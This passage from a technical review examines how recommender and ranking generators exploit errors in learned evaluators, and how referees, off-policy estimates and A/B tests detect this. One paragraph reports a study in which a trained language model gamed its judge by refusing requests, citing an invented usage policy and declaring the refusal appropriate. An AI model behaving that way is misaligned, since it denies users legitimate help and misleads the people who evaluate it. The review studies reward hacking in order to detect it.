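| PPO | Training reward | 7.100 | 6.784 | 0.32 |
| EG-Rerank | Training reward | 7.365 | 6.962 | 0.40 |

The deep Q-network and Monte Carlo control both estimate how many purchases will follow from each choice, the first using a learned network and the second using sampled lists.

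The overestimate stays small until the score passes about 6.4. From ListNet to Monte Carlo control, the score rises by 0.74 and the true value by 0.72. From Monte Carlo control to PPO, the score rises by 0.73 but the true value by only 0.48. The rows are different algorithms, not stages of a single training run, so they only suggest what would happen as one generator trained for longer. The large gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, because EG-Rerank's two averages varied between runs by only about 0.01.

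In these simulation results, the list-level score is inflated, but the true value never falls. A shop that trusted the evaluator would still have chosen the best of the six methods.

The results might be worse in a real shop. The simulated customers buy between five and seven of the 15 items on every page, while the AliExpress log held roughly one purchase per hundred lists, so each simulated list gave the evaluator far more training signal. Each item also appeared in about 4,500 of the 300,000 training lists. With so many examples of every item, the evaluator probably made its larger errors on combinations of items, but the published scores are totals that do not separate these from errors on individual items.

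Huzhang and colleagues used a second evaluator, independent of the one that trained the generator, to forecast the results of A/B tests on the live site. It predicted that EG-Rerank would beat the existing ranking model by 9.94%, but the conversion rate rose by only 2.22%. The same evaluator had also predicted a gain of 15.2% for the existing model over no re-ranking, when the actual gain was 5.96%. The existing model learned from logged purchases, not from an evaluator, so exploitation can't explain that overestimate. The overestimate for EG-Rerank resembles exploitation of an error that both evaluators share, but it may have another cause.

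So the forecast was about 2.6 times too high for a method that could not have exploited an evaluator and 4.5 times too high for one that could. Exploitation would produce a difference in this direction, but two comparisons are too few to show that it did. The two measures also differ slightly, since the evaluator predicts purchases per page and the conversion rate counts purchases per customer. As in the simulation, the generator still helped, with the higher conversion rate on 13 of the 14 days in a separate comparison.

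### A newer system whose score has no units

*OneTrans-GSR* (2026), from ByteDance, trains a single generator to combine products, short videos, livestreams and advertisements on one shopping page. Several frozen copies of a reward model score each complete list for clicks, orders and sales value, and another model predicts repeat purchases. In live tests, sales value per user was 2.63% higher and the repurchase rate 2.03% higher than under a system that used an evaluator to choose among proposed lists.

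These gains are good evidence that the generator improved the site. They do not show how much of the rise in its reward reflected real improvement, because a generator can exploit some of the evaluator's errors and still improve the site overall. Subtracting the true value from the score, as in the AliExpress simulation, would not show this either, because *OneTrans-GSR* uses its scores to compare lists, not to forecast clicks or sales.

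The training loss explains why. For clicks, the reward model learns to separate lists that received at least one click from lists that received none, and each clicked list counts in proportion to its number of clicks. A perfectly fitted model would then give a list the score

E[*Y*] / P(*Y* = 0),

where *Y* is the number of clicks. Suppose one list averages 2 clicks but half its viewers click nothing, and another averages 1.5 clicks with only 10% clicking nothing. Their scores are 4 and 15, so the reward favours the list with fewer clicks. A company might well want that, since more of its users find something to click. But anyone who measured success by total clicks would see the reward rise while the clicks fell, even though the model had made no prediction error.

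The synthetic benchmark that Qiu and colleagues used is not useful for studying exploitation, because its page scores are exact, so the generator has no errors to exploit.

### Recommending the same few products to everyone

The most detailed evidence comes from an item-level reward. In *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to recommend the next product for a shopper to buy. They trained it first on purchase histories, then with reinforcement learning. The rewards came from a frozen collaborative-filtering model, which predicts a shopper's interests from the behaviour of many shoppers. It scored each candidate product the language model generated separately.

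Li and colleagues used Amazon data on beauty products and sports equipment. They tested two ways for the language model to name a product, by a short sequence of codes based on its description or by a single dedicated token. They measured exposure by counting the different products the model ranked first across all test shoppers. The hit rate is the share of shoppers whose next purchase was among the model's ten recommendations.

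| Data and naming scheme | Different first products, before | After | Hit rate, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, code sequences | 1,317 | 837 | 8.51% | 8.43% |
| Sports, code sequences | 840 | 169 | 4.73% | 4.18% |
| Beauty, single tokens | 857 | 544 | 8.99% | 8.88% |
| Sports, single tokens | 463 | 168 | 4.87% | 4.96% |

Li and colleagues define "exposure collapse" as a fall of at least 30% in the count, and it happened in all four settings. The hit rate hardly changed in three of them, so a team that checked only average accuracy could have missed the problem. The hit rate fell more for shoppers with less common tastes, by 9% to 56% among those whose next purchase was a product of middling popularity.

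Reinforcement learning alone did not cause the collapse. When Li and colleagues replaced the scores with random numbers, the count stayed within 21 products of its starting value. Rewarding matches with the shopper's real next purchase raised the count on the beauty data and lowered it by at most 13% on the sports data.

The scoring model's top recommendations were also varied. When used directly to rank all 7,819 beauty products for the same shoppers, it put 3,407 different products first, about four times as many as the language model trained on its scores. But its hit rate was 6.95%, below the 8.51% that the language model had reached before it received any reward, so the scores had limited scope to make the language model more accurate.

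### The part of the score that ignores the user

To explain the collapse, Li and colleagues split each score *r*(*u*, *i*), for user *u* and item *i*, into two parts:

*r*(*u*, *i*) = *m*(*i*) + ε(*u*, *i*).

The first part, *m*(*i*), is the item's average score across a large sample of user histories. The remainder, ε(*u*, *i*), is the item's score for user *u* minus that average.

Suppose a shop sells a kettle and a coffee grinder to equal numbers of tea drinkers and coffee drinkers, and a scoring model gives these scores:

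| | Tea drinker | Coffee drinker | Average | Remainders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | 8 | 6 | 7 | +1 and −1 |
| Grinder | 3 | 7 | 5 | −2 and +2 |

Recommending a kettle to the tea drinker and a grinder to the coffee drinker earns the highest average reward, 7.5. Recommending the kettle to everyone earns 7, and choosing at random earns 6. A generator can therefore achieve two-thirds of the possible improvement over random choice just by learning that the kettle has a high average reward, and it needs to tell users apart only for the remaining third.

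Li and colleagues trained with GRPO, which still rewards a policy for recommending products that score highly for every user. Subtracting the group's average reward cancels any tendency to score one user higher than another, but these products keep their advantage in every comparison.

Li and colleagues tested the two parts separately on the beauty data with code sequences. The generator put only 32 different products first when trained on the item averages alone, and its hit rate fell to 3.18%. When trained only on the remainders, it put 1,830 products first, more than before reinforcement learning began. Doubling the weight on the averages reduced the number of different products put first from 837 to 358. Their proposed correction, per-item centering, subtracts the averages, and a second version, per-item standardisation, also rescales the remainders.

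The 1% of products with the highest average scores made up between 18% and 29% of the products that the generator proposed during one set of training runs. Popularity only partly explains the average scores, accounting for 38% of their variation on the beauty data and 67% on the sports data.

Stronger optimisation made the collapse worse. With single tokens on the beauty data, the generator ranked 776 different products first at a low learning rate, 544 at the standard rate and 482 at a high rate. Variety did not recover at the highest rate, which is some evidence against the explanation that the generator was merely learning the averages first and the differences between users later. The count also fell with three other scoring models and with two larger language models, whose hit rates rose at the same time. A tenfold stronger KL penalty made almost no difference.

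It is less clear whether all of this counts as exploitation. The case is strongest for the sports data with code sequences, where the hit rate fell by 12% as recommendations narrowed. On the beauty data, variety fell sharply, but the experiment doesn't show a clear loss of value to the average shopper. Two products can be equally likely to match the next purchase, and a generator that always picks the same one loses no accuracy. The shop may still care, because sellers of the other products lose exposure.

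### Rewards that rise while accuracy falls

*Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a more obvious failure. It compares four item-level rewards for a language model that recommends products. The exact-match reward is 1 if the model names the product the user chose next and 0 otherwise. The ranking reward adds a penalty for wrong products, which is larger for those to which the model assigned the highest probability. The semantic reward measures how closely the text of the recommended product resembles that of the right one. The collaborative reward is the score from SASRec, the type of model Li and colleagues used.

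On Amazon data for industrial and scientific products, the results were:

| Reward | Hit rate, top 5 | Hit rate, top 10 | NDCG, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 14.47% | 17.07% | 0.126 |
| Exact match | 14.43% | 17.05% | 0.122 |
| Semantic | 5.69% | 5.87% | 0.039 |
| Collaborative | 5.40% | 8.89% | 0.041 |

The semantic and collaborative rewards kept rising during training even as recommendation accuracy declined. The model therefore learned to increase its reward, but a higher reward no longer indicated higher accuracy, so the low accuracy figures can't be explained only by a failure to learn.

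A ranking policy can earn a high reward for text similarity without finding the right product. If a customer wants a 5 mm drill bit, a 6 mm bit would get nearly full marks because its description is almost the same, but it is no use for a 5 mm hole. The hit rates may reflect this problem. Extending the list from five products to ten raised the hit rate by 2.62 percentage points under the exact-match reward but by only 0.18 under the semantic reward. Lists full of near-duplicates would produce that pattern, although other causes could too. The accuracy measure is also strict, since some customers would have been happy with a close substitute.

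The collaborative result resembles one from Li and colleagues. When SASRec ranked products itself, it reached an NDCG of 0.081 on this dataset, about twice that of the language model trained on its scores. In both studies, the scoring model outperformed the generator that learned from it, on accuracy in Li and colleagues' study and on variety in the other.

Accuracy fell much further here, and one likely reason is the starting point. The ranking-reward figures match those of a model that received no supervised training on purchase histories, so the comparison of the four rewards probably started from such a model, whereas Li and colleagues began with a model that already made good recommendations. Tan and colleagues also used a learning rate at least three times as high. A generator that starts with little knowledge of users and changes quickly depends more on its reward, so errors in the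 reward should harm it more.

### Improving the training objective without a reward model

Similar failures occur in item-level training that uses no separate evaluator. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, gives a language model pairs of items, one that the user chose and one that the user did not. Training widens the margin

β [log(π(*a*) / π₀(*a*)) − log(π(*b*) / π₀(*b*))],

where *a* is the chosen item, *b* is the other one, π₀ is the starting model and β is a constant. The margin acts as an implicit reward. Tan and colleagues found that it, too, could improve while the quality of recommendations did not.

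The margin can widen even when the chosen item becomes less likely. Suppose both items start with a 10% probability, and training reduces the chosen item to 5% and the other to 1%. The margin rises from zero to 1.61β, although the model is now half as likely to recommend the chosen item. The 14 percentage points lost by the pair go to other items, some of which may overtake the chosen one.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in LLM-based Recommendation* (ICML 2026) also describes models that improve on their training objective while their recommendations stagnate or get worse. It traces the problem to a common behaviour in preference training. The paper's proposed method, SIRIUS, adds training signals that help the model separate relevant items from irrelevant ones, so that it does not focus too narrowly on a few comparisons. This improved recommendations on several benchmarks and reduced the tendency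 to optimise the wrong objective.

The remedy makes sense in the example above, since more comparisons would be likely to include the items that overtook the right one. It would help less in a list-level system, where the evaluator can already score any list the generator produces. More comparisons would only apply the same faulty score more often, unless they came with new user responses.

### What should carry over to whole lists

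The problem most likely to carry over from single-item to list-level rewards is that some items score highly for everyone. In an evaluator that adds up item predictions, an item with an inflated average prediction raises the score of every list that includes it. An evaluator that predicts the whole list at once could have the same weakness if adding a certain product raised the predicted score of almost any page. The generator could then gain a lot by learning which products to include everywhere, as in the kettle and grinder example. This is an inference, since Li and colleagues' experiments rewarded only single items.

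The effect on exposure might be smaller in re-ranking. Li and colleagues' generator could recommend any product in the catalogue to any user, while a re-ranker chooses from a few dozen candidates that earlier stages have already matched to the user. If a kettle is a candidate for 2% of requests, the re-ranker can show it in at most 2% of lists. The number of different products shown across the site could therefore look normal even if the re-ranker chose the kettle every time it was a candidate. Measuring how often the re-ranker shows an item when it is a candidate would be more informative.

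The same reasoning suggests that a generator could learn a page template. If an evaluator overrates any page with one expensive product between two cheap ones, the generator could use this arrangement for kettles, lamps and running shoes alike. Every page would contain different items, so counting items would not expose the pattern, although comparing prices or categories by position might. The closest evidence comes from outside recommendation, where the language model described in the previous section learned to add the same empty phrases to its mathematical answers. None of the ranking experiments above tests for templates directly. Production rules may prevent some of them. *OneTrans-GSR*, for example, limits repetition and the share of each content type while it builds the page.

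Misjudged context effects can arise only when the reward depends on an item's neighbours. An item-level score for a kettle is the same whether the page contains one other kettle or nine. The studies by Li and Tan and their colleagues used item-level scores, so they provide no evidence either way about pages like List C, which has nine expensive kettles. The AliExpress simulation is more relevant because variety affects purchases in it, and its 0.40 overestimate may come partly from misjudging that effect. Checking the evaluator's estimates of the base purchase rates and the variety effect separately would test this, and is possible in a simulator whose rule is known.

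The item-level results also do not show how large these effects would be for lists. The fall from 1,317 products to 837 depends on the catalogue, the scoring model and the amount of training, so such figures cannot be assumed to hold for a re-ranker. A list-level reward might not fail as badly as the semantic one did.

### When the click forecast is right

A generator can do harm by doing what an accurate score rewards, as with the misleading thumbnails in the previous section. *PushGen* (2025) describes a language model that writes notifications to attract users to videos. Its reward scores each notification separately, not a list. Eye-catching details, such as a pop idol's name or a specific number, often make people much more likely to tap.

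A model that predicts more clicks for such notifications may be right, because an idol's name attracts people whether or not the idol appears in the video. *PushGen* warns that using reinforcement learning to increase clicks can teach the generator to invent details, but gives no figures for how often this happened. Its developers kept the click model for choosing among notifications and postponed using it for training. This fits the first section's distinction between selection and training, since a generator trained to imitate real notifications will seldom produce a false one for the click model to choose.

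On a ranked page, the generator cannot invent a product or rewrite a title, but it can choose items whose sellers have done so.

Changing the target from clicks to purchases or viewing reduces this problem but does not remove it. Park, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *More Than What Was Chosen*, point out that recommender systems usually assume behaviour reveals what people want, although real choices are often noisy and inconsistent. Noise that differs from person to person mostly averages out in a large log, but a consistent pull towards misleading titles remains and affects both training and testing. In the hit rates used by the item-level studies, a recommendation counts as correct when it matches the user's next recorded choice, even if that choice was a purchase the user later regretted.

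## Checking whether a gain is real

When a generator's score rises, the company needs to know how much of the rise users would notice. Only a live test can settle this, but live tests are slow, and a poor ranking can drive customers away. It therefore makes sense to reject bad generators with faster, safer checks first.

### Warning signs during training

The easiest check is to plot the training score alongside a measure that training does not use and see whether the two diverge. Scoring new requests with the evaluator used in training, as Qiu and colleagues do to choose which version of each generator to keep, is not enough. This can detect a generator that has memorised its training requests, but not one that exploits the evaluator, because the evaluator overrates the same kinds of page on new requests.

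Human ratings are a more independent measure. Bhatt and colleagues trained RewardRank on real clicks from the search engine Baidu, then tested it on human relevance ratings that no method had used in training. Its DCG was 5.83 over the top five results, against 5.45 for the best earlier method, and 8.42 against 8.23 over the top ten. A generator that had exploited its reward model by promoting irrelevant documents would probably have done worse. But each rating covers a single document, so this test cannot show how well the results work together on a page.

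A fall in an item-level metric does not prove that a policy is exploiting the evaluator. On AliExpress, Huzhang and colleagues measured how often each model ranked a purchased item above an unpurchased one from the same logged page. The existing model did so 78.3% of the time and EG-Rerank 51.2%, barely better than random ordering. EG-Rerank still produced more sales in the live test, so a team that relied on this metric would have rejected a real improvement.

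Disagreement between evaluators is another warning sign. A team can train several evaluators on the same logs, each from different random starting weights, and compare their scores. If the scores typically differ by 3% on logged lists but by 15% on the generator's lists, the generator is probably producing lists that the logs contain little information about. Agreement is less informative, because evaluators with the same design can make the same errors on unfamiliar lists.

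Researchers can directly measure how far generated lists are from the logged ones. Huzhang and colleagues drew a two-dimensional map of real and generated lists for the search "phone screen protectors". EG-Rerank's lists were further from the real ones than the lists from EG-Rerank+, the version that discourages unusual lists. They had first removed the 20% of lists furthest from the centre of each group to reduce noise, but a search for exploitation should start with those outliers. A simpler measure is the share of product pairs on a generated page that have ever appeared together in the log. List C, the page with nine expensive kettles, would stand out because few logged pages contain even two.

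Falling item coverage can reveal a problem that accuracy doesn't show. In the item-level experiments, exposure collapsed while the hit rate hardly changed. Loss of variety in the generator's choices is harder to interpret, because GRPO's generators put nearly all the probability on one option at each choice and still came within two percentage points of the best method in every test on recommendation data.

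None of these signs alone distinguishes exploitation from improvement. A generator that learns to produce better lists will also produce lists that differ more from those in the log, and showing some products less often may be justified.

### Referees and the errors they share

A referee is a second evaluator, never used for training, that scores the finished generator's lists. For the two public datasets in their comparison of training methods, Qiu and colleagues trained the referee on both the training logs and logs from the test period. On held-out sessions from KuaiRand, the main evaluator ranked a clicked item above an unclicked one 77.7% of the time, and the referee did so 77.8% of the time. For purchases in RL4RS, the figures were 91.2% and 91.9%. The two models were about equally accurate on logged pages, but these figures do not show whether they made the same mistakes.

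Shared mistakes are likely because both models learned from the same training logs. On the content feed, the referee for each test day learned only from that day's pages, so it shared no training pages with the main evaluator. But it was the same type of model, and its data came from the same feed. Whole-page policy improvement gained 14.03%, 14.82% and 12.91% on the three days, compared with 12.69%, 13.55% and 12.02% for DeGRe. One referee's random errors are unlikely to explain such a consistent lead, but an error common to all the referees could.

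A referee can greatly overstate a gain even if it shares only part of the evaluator's error. In an earlier example, choosing the highest-scoring of 100 lists raised the score by 0.135 purchases but the true value by only 0.019. Divide the evaluator's error into a shared part *S*, which the referee also has, and a private part *P*. If both are normal and independent of the true value *X*, the referee reports this fraction of the predicted gain:

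(Var(*X*) + Var(*S*)) / (Var(*X*) + Var(*S*) + Var(*P*)).

If half of the error variance is shared, the referee's score rises by 0.077 on average, which is 57% of the training-score gain of 0.135 and about four times the real gain. The average rise would be 0.019 with no shared error and the full 0.135 if all the error were shared. A large drop from the training score to the referee's score is therefore good evidence of exploitation, but a small drop is weak evidence that the gain is real.

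The percentage gain measured by a referee also depends on how the test is set up. In the KuaiRand experiments, the generator could choose from extra videos that the user saw during the next 24 hours. A live system would not have that list. Qiu and colleagues describe their figures as offline estimates, not forecasts of live gains.

An experiment with language models shows that training can produce outputs that score well with a judge for the wrong reasons. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a large model as the gold-standard judge and trained smaller judges on its ratings. They then trained other language models to earn high scores from the smaller judges. When the smaller judges output only a score, their scores kept rising during training while the large judge's scores began to fall, which revealed the problem.

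When the smaller judges reasoned in writing before scoring, the gold-standard score rose too. But one trained model had learned to refuse requests, cite an invented usage policy, and declare the refusal appropriate. These answers also won about 90% of comparisons with a commercial model's answers in a creative-writing benchmark judged by another model. Liu and colleagues had already added instructions against manipulative answers to the large judge's prompt. The reasoning judges had learned from that judge's reasoning and may have picked up its weaknesses.

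Anyone who read the answers would have noticed the trick. The equivalent check in ranking is to look at the pages with the highest scores and those whose scores rose most during training. A page of nearly identical kettles is easy to spot this way, but it is harder to notice that the evaluator slightly overestimates how many users scroll past the first video.

### Simulated users

A simulator can give the true value of any list, because its designers write the rule for how users respond. Qiu and colleagues, for example, could check every order of ten items in their synthetic benchmark. The simulated users respond to position, repeated topics, topics that go well together, and runs of items in the same format. They may leave after a satisfying click or after a screen with nothing they want.

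Whole-page policy improvement reached 97.16% of the best possible score, compared with 94.64% for PPO and 88.92% for GRPO. Qiu and colleagues also scored the same orders without the effects of context, and the two leading methods were almost equal, with 75.01% of the best possible score for whole-page policy improvement and 75.16% for PPO. Context added 22.15 and 19.48 percentage points respectively, so the whole lead over PPO came from arranging the items better.

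The methods were trained on exact scores, which have no errors to exploit, so these results compare only how well the methods search. A method that searches better might exploit a faulty evaluator more. Researchers could test this by showing the simulated users pages like those in the logs, training an evaluator on the responses, training the generators on that evaluator, and using the simulator only for the final scores. The AliExpress simulation was set up this way, which made it possible to see the gap between score and true value.

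The two test beds for RewardRank also put a learned reward model between the simulator and the generator. In the first, PO-Eval, the simulator is a click model that Bhatt and colleagues took from earlier work on Baidu's search logs. It multiplies the probability that a user looks at a position by the probability that the user, having looked, clicks on the document there. The simulator generates the clicks that train the reward model, then calculates the chance of at least one click on the final rankings.

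In PO-Eval, the logged rankings had a 47.5% chance of a click, and the best possible rankings had 55.3%. RewardRank reached 53.6%, or 78% of the possible improvement, while the best conventional method reached 52.5%, or 64%. Documents do not affect each other in PO-Eval's click model, so RewardRank's advantage may come from handling position better. PO-Eval could also be a useful test for one kind of exploitation, because any interaction between documents that the reward model learns from it is an error.

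The second test bed, LAU-Eval, uses a language model to simulate a shopper. The prompt describes the shopper's biases about position, brand, colour and irrelevant products, and the model outputs whether the shopper buys. The Amazon data does not record the order in which shoppers saw the products, so Bhatt and colleagues created five random orders of eight products for each query.

These random orders led to a purchase 49.7% of the time, compared with 56.1% for RewardRank's orders. For the conventional methods, the paper's results table gives 52.1% to 52.8%, while its text gives 50.0% to 51.3%. RewardRank leads them by more than three percentage points in either case. Choosing by NDCG would have favoured the random orders, which scored 0.496, over RewardRank's, which scored only 0.401.

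LAU-Eval includes the context effects that PO-Eval lacks, but the same prompt produces both the training labels and the final test. The result shows that RewardRank can learn a simulated shopper's rule from examples, but not whether real shoppers follow that rule. Any quirk of the language model also counts as a genuine preference. The random orders give the reward model much broader coverage than a shop's log would, which probably makes the policy less likely to exploit the reward model's errors than it would be in practice.

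### Reweighting the log

Off-policy estimation uses responses to logged lists to estimate how a different generator would perform. One approach, the direct method, averages a learned model's predictions for the new lists. For example, *Probabilistic Rank and Reward* (Aouali, Ait Sidi Hammou and colleagues, 2022) models pages on which a user can click at most one item, and predicts the probability of a click at each position and of no click. Such a model could be used to check a gain in the training score. If the model is the training evaluator itself, the direct method returns the average training score.

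Inverse propensity scoring, or IPS, uses recorded outcomes instead of predictions. Suppose the old system showed list *x* with probability μ(*x* | *c*), and the new generator would show it with probability π(*x* | *c*). From *n* logged requests with outcomes *y*ᵢ, the estimate is

(1/*n*) Σ *w*ᵢ *y*ᵢ, with weights *w*ᵢ = π(*x*ᵢ | *c*ᵢ) / μ(*x*ᵢ | *c*ᵢ).

A list that the new generator would show twice as often as the old one counts double. The calculation doesn't use the evaluator, so the evaluator's errors cannot affect the result.

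In the kettle example from the first section, training with the weak KL penalty raised List C's share from 1% to 93%, so each logged showing of List C gets a weight of 93. If the starting generator produced a log of 10,000 showings, about 100 would be of List C, with around six purchases. The estimate for the trained generator would average 6.4 purchases per 100 showings, with a standard error of about 2.3. That is imprecise but far below the evaluator's 14.8, so the shop would discover the exploitation without showing the new pages to anyone.

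This works only because the log contains List C. Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, prove that IPS in effect counts every list missing from the log as worth nothing. Two common variants fail differently. Normalised IPS divides by the sum of the weights instead of by *n*, so it ignores the missing lists. A doubly robust estimate starts from the evaluator's prediction and uses the log to correct it:

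(1/*n*) Σ [*r*(*c*ᵢ, π) + *w*ᵢ (*y*ᵢ − *r*(*c*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ))],

where *r*(*c*, π) is the average score of the new generator's lists for request *c*. The table gives the average result of each method, in purchases per 100 showings. The correct answer is 6.4.

| Method | List C is 1% of the log | List C is not in the log |
|---|---|---|
| IPS | 6.4 | 0.8 |
| Normalised IPS | 6.4 | 11.9 |
| Doubly robust | 6.4 | 14.8 |

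The log doesn't contain List C, and the evaluator is right about Lists A and B, so the doubly robust method has no errors to correct and returns the inflated training score. The problem is visible in the weights, which should average about 1 but here average 0.07, because the log covers only 7% of what the trained generator shows. A team should check this average before trusting any of the three estimates.

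### The price of smaller weights

Even when the log covers every list, the weights can be too large to use. Suppose the old system showed all 10! orders of ten items equally often, and the new generator always shows one of them. Each logged page in that order gets a weight of 3,628,800, and every other page gets zero. A log of a million requests has a 76% chance of containing no matching page, in which case the estimate is zero. If exactly one page matches and it led to a purchase, the estimate is 3.6 purchases per request.

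Researchers reduce the weights by assuming that only part of the list affects each response. The table shows the largest weight under several assumptions for the same ten items.

| Method | Assumption | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|
| IPS | None | 3,628,800 |
| Cascade | A response depends on the item and those above it | 10 at the first position, 720 at the third, 3,628,800 at the last |
| Independent | A response depends only on the item and its position | 10 |
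| Pseudoinverse | The list's value is a sum of separate contributions from each item in its position | 82 |

*Counterfactual Evaluation of Slate Recommendations with Sequential Reward Interactions* (2020) introduced the cascade method because items in a list affect each other, which the independent method ignores. Both the cascade method and the AliExpress evaluator assume that an item affects only the items below it, so neither will detect the effect of lower items on higher ones if shoppers also look back up the page.

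*Off-policy evaluation for slate recommendation* (Swaminathan, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2016) introduced the pseudoinverse method, which needs only one outcome for the whole list and estimates the separate contributions by linear regression. If the old system showed all 10! orders equally often, as above, a logged page that matches the new order in *M* positions gets the weight 9*M* − 8, which ranges from −8 to 82. If the log includes some uniformly random lists, the amount of data the method needs grows roughly with the number of positions times the number of candidates, while the amount IPS needs grows exponentially with the length of the list.

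The saving comes from assuming that items don't interact, but interactions are the main reason to use a list-level evaluator. If most logged pages contain one expensive kettle or none, the regression may assign the same benefit to every expensive kettle and score a page with nine above a page with one, so the check would repeat the evaluator's mistake.

Iguchi and Kishimoto (2026), in *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior*, measured the error these assumptions cause on synthetic data. Their simulated users differed in which items affected their responses. They added a doubly robust correction to an existing adaptive method, which estimates which items affect each user's responses and weights only those items. The table shows the results for lists of 14 items and 8,000 logged lists, where the total error is the squared bias plus the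 variance.

| Method | Squared bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPS | 0.69 | 796 | 797 |
| Cascade | 2.58 | 50.3 | 52.9 |
| Independent | 18.0 | 0.006 | 18.0 |
| Adaptive | 4.04 | 6.54 | 10.6 |
| Adaptive, doubly robust | 1.02 | 5.62 | 6.6 |

The independent method's small error bars are misleading. Its variance is tiny, so it would give nearly the same wrong answer every time. More data does not help. With 8-item lists and 32,000 logged lists, its total error was 7.8, while plain IPS had improved to 1.4. The doubly robust version was the best of the five, but it is guaranteed to have zero bias only when we know which items affect each user, and Iguchi and Kishimoto have not yet tested it on real logs.

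### Logs with only one list per request

Many production systems always show the same list for the same request. Bhatt and colleagues note that companies design them this way for stability and trust. For a given request, each possible list then has a probability of either one or zero of being shown, and the logs contain no matching data for a generator that would change every page.

Considering each position separately barely helps. In an example by Tanaka and colleagues, the old system always shows three items in one of their six possible orders, and the new generator uses that order 10% of the time. The log covers one of the six orders and only three of the nine item-position pairs. Better calculations cannot replace the missing data. *Quotient DAGs for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) describes how to compute the exact probability that a system shows a given set of items, however it assembled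 them, but notes that this does not help with sets the old system never showed. *Efficient Offline Learning of Ranking Policies via Top-k Policy Decomposition* (2026) notes that full coverage is hard to achieve with so many possible actions.

Tanaka and colleagues propose using the randomness in users' clicks instead. If 20% of users clicked on an item under the old ranking and 48% would click on it under the new one, each logged purchase that followed a click on that item counts 2.4 times. The item only needs to have appeared somewhere on the old page with some chance of being clicked. The method also assumes that what users do after a click does not depend on the other items. On data from the video app Kuaishou, it had lower error than the IPS, cascade and independent methods, although some bias remained when both systems always showed a single list.

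However, nobody has seen the new lists, so a platform must again rely on a learned model to predict their click rates. If the outcome of interest is the click itself and the model is right about the logged lists, the weighted sum equals the model's forecast for the new lists. The method therefore cannot check an evaluator that predicts clicks. It is more useful for purchases or watch time, but an inflated click forecast would still inflate the result.

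### Live tests

An A/B test avoids these problems by showing the new lists to users. In the AliExpress tests, each system served about a million users and ten million pages a day, and each test lasted more than a week. The previous section compared two of these tests with a referee's forecasts, and the table adds the third.

| Change | Referee's predicted gain | Actual gain in conversion rate |
|---|---|---|
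| From no re-ranking to the existing model | 15.2% | 5.96% |
| From the existing model to EG-Rerank | 9.94% | 2.22% |
| From EG-Rerank to EG-Rerank+ | 0.81% | 0.63% |

The referee identified the better system in all three comparisons and put the gains in the right order, but it overstated them by factors of 2.6, 4.5 and 1.3. These factors differ too much for a single correction to have fixed the forecasts. The third forecast may have been closest because both generators in that comparison had trained on an evaluator's score, so the errors they exploited partly cancelled out. With only three comparisons, this could also be chance.

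Live results are also uncertain. EG-Rerank's daily advantage over the existing model ranged from −0.17 to 3.43 percentage points over 14 days. If the days are independent, the average has a standard error of about 0.3 points, so the 2.22% gain is convincing and clearly below the forecast. EG-Rerank+'s 0.63% gain is less certain. Its daily figures had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so after a week the gain would be only about two standard errors above zero.

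In the simulation, the evaluator's score identified the better of two methods about 90% of the time. This figure comes from the normalised Kendall distance, the share of pairs that two measures put in opposite orders. Across 24 methods, the distance from the true value was 0.099 for the evaluator's score and 0.730 for NDCG. Random guessing would give about 0.5, so choosing the method with the lower NDCG would usually have been right. NDCG did so badly because the methods trained on an evaluator changed the logged order most, which lowered their NDCG, but also produced the most sales.

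This result supports using an evaluator to choose between very different methods. It gives weaker support for using one to decide when to stop training, because successive versions of the same generator differ much less and are optimised against the same evaluator errors. Many of the 276 pairs are also easy to rank, such as a conventional method with 5.6 purchases per list and a generator with 7.0.

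A/B tests need many users because most of the variation in purchases has nothing to do with the ranking. *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation* (2026) presents a method that reduces this noise by using the overlap between the two systems' rankings. The simplest version works well when the rankings are similar, but it has higher variance than an ordinary A/B test when they differ greatly, as they may after long training. Subtracting a suitable baseline from the outcome at each position prevents this.

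A live test can also measure over-optimisation directly, by comparing the evaluator's scores for the new lists with how users responded to them. But, as with the misleading thumbnails, the test can reveal harm only in the outcomes that the company records.

### A release decision

Suppose a shop with a 5% conversion rate has saved three versions of a generator, from early, midway and late in training. The shop's current system sometimes swaps products at random, so the log includes some of the lists these versions produce. The table gives invented results, with changes measured against the current system.

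| Check | Early | Midway | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training evaluator's score | +5% | +11% | +19% |
| Referee's score | +4% | +7% | +6% |
| Disagreement between evaluators, compared with logged lists | 1.1 times | 1.5 times | 4 times |
| Different products shown | −2% | −6% | −35% |
| NDCG | −3% | −9% | −15% |
| Average weight | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Doubly robust estimate | +3% | +6% | +17% |

The shop rejects the late version even though its training score is the highest. The referee's score has started to fall, the evaluators disagree widely, and many products have disappeared. The doubly robust estimate is a favourable 17%, but the average weight shows that the log covers only about a tenth of the new lists, so most of the estimate is the evaluator's own prediction. Staff looking at the highest-scoring pages find rows of nearly identical kettles.

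NDCG falls for all three versions, but the team does not reject the other two for that reason, since any generator that reorders successful pages will tend to lower NDCG. The referee rates the midway version higher than the early one, but the early one depends less on predictions for unfamiliar lists, so the shop decides to test both. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in conversion from 5.0% to 5.1%, it needs about 750,000 customers in each of three groups, including one that keeps the current system, or 2.25 million in total.

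In the live test, conversion rises by 1.9% with the early version and 3.0% with the midway version, each with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. Returns and complaints do not change noticeably. Both versions beat the current system, but the difference between them is too small for the test to show which is better. The shop releases the midway version because its estimated gain is higher, and keeps 5% of customers on the old ranking for another month to see whether the gain lasts.

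## Keeping the policy and the evaluator's data close together

An evaluator is least reliable on lists unlike those it learned from, and training pushes the generator towards such lists. A platform can reduce this mismatch by keeping the generator close to the logged lists, or by showing users some of the generator's new lists and training the evaluator on their responses.

### A third model that compares lists with the log

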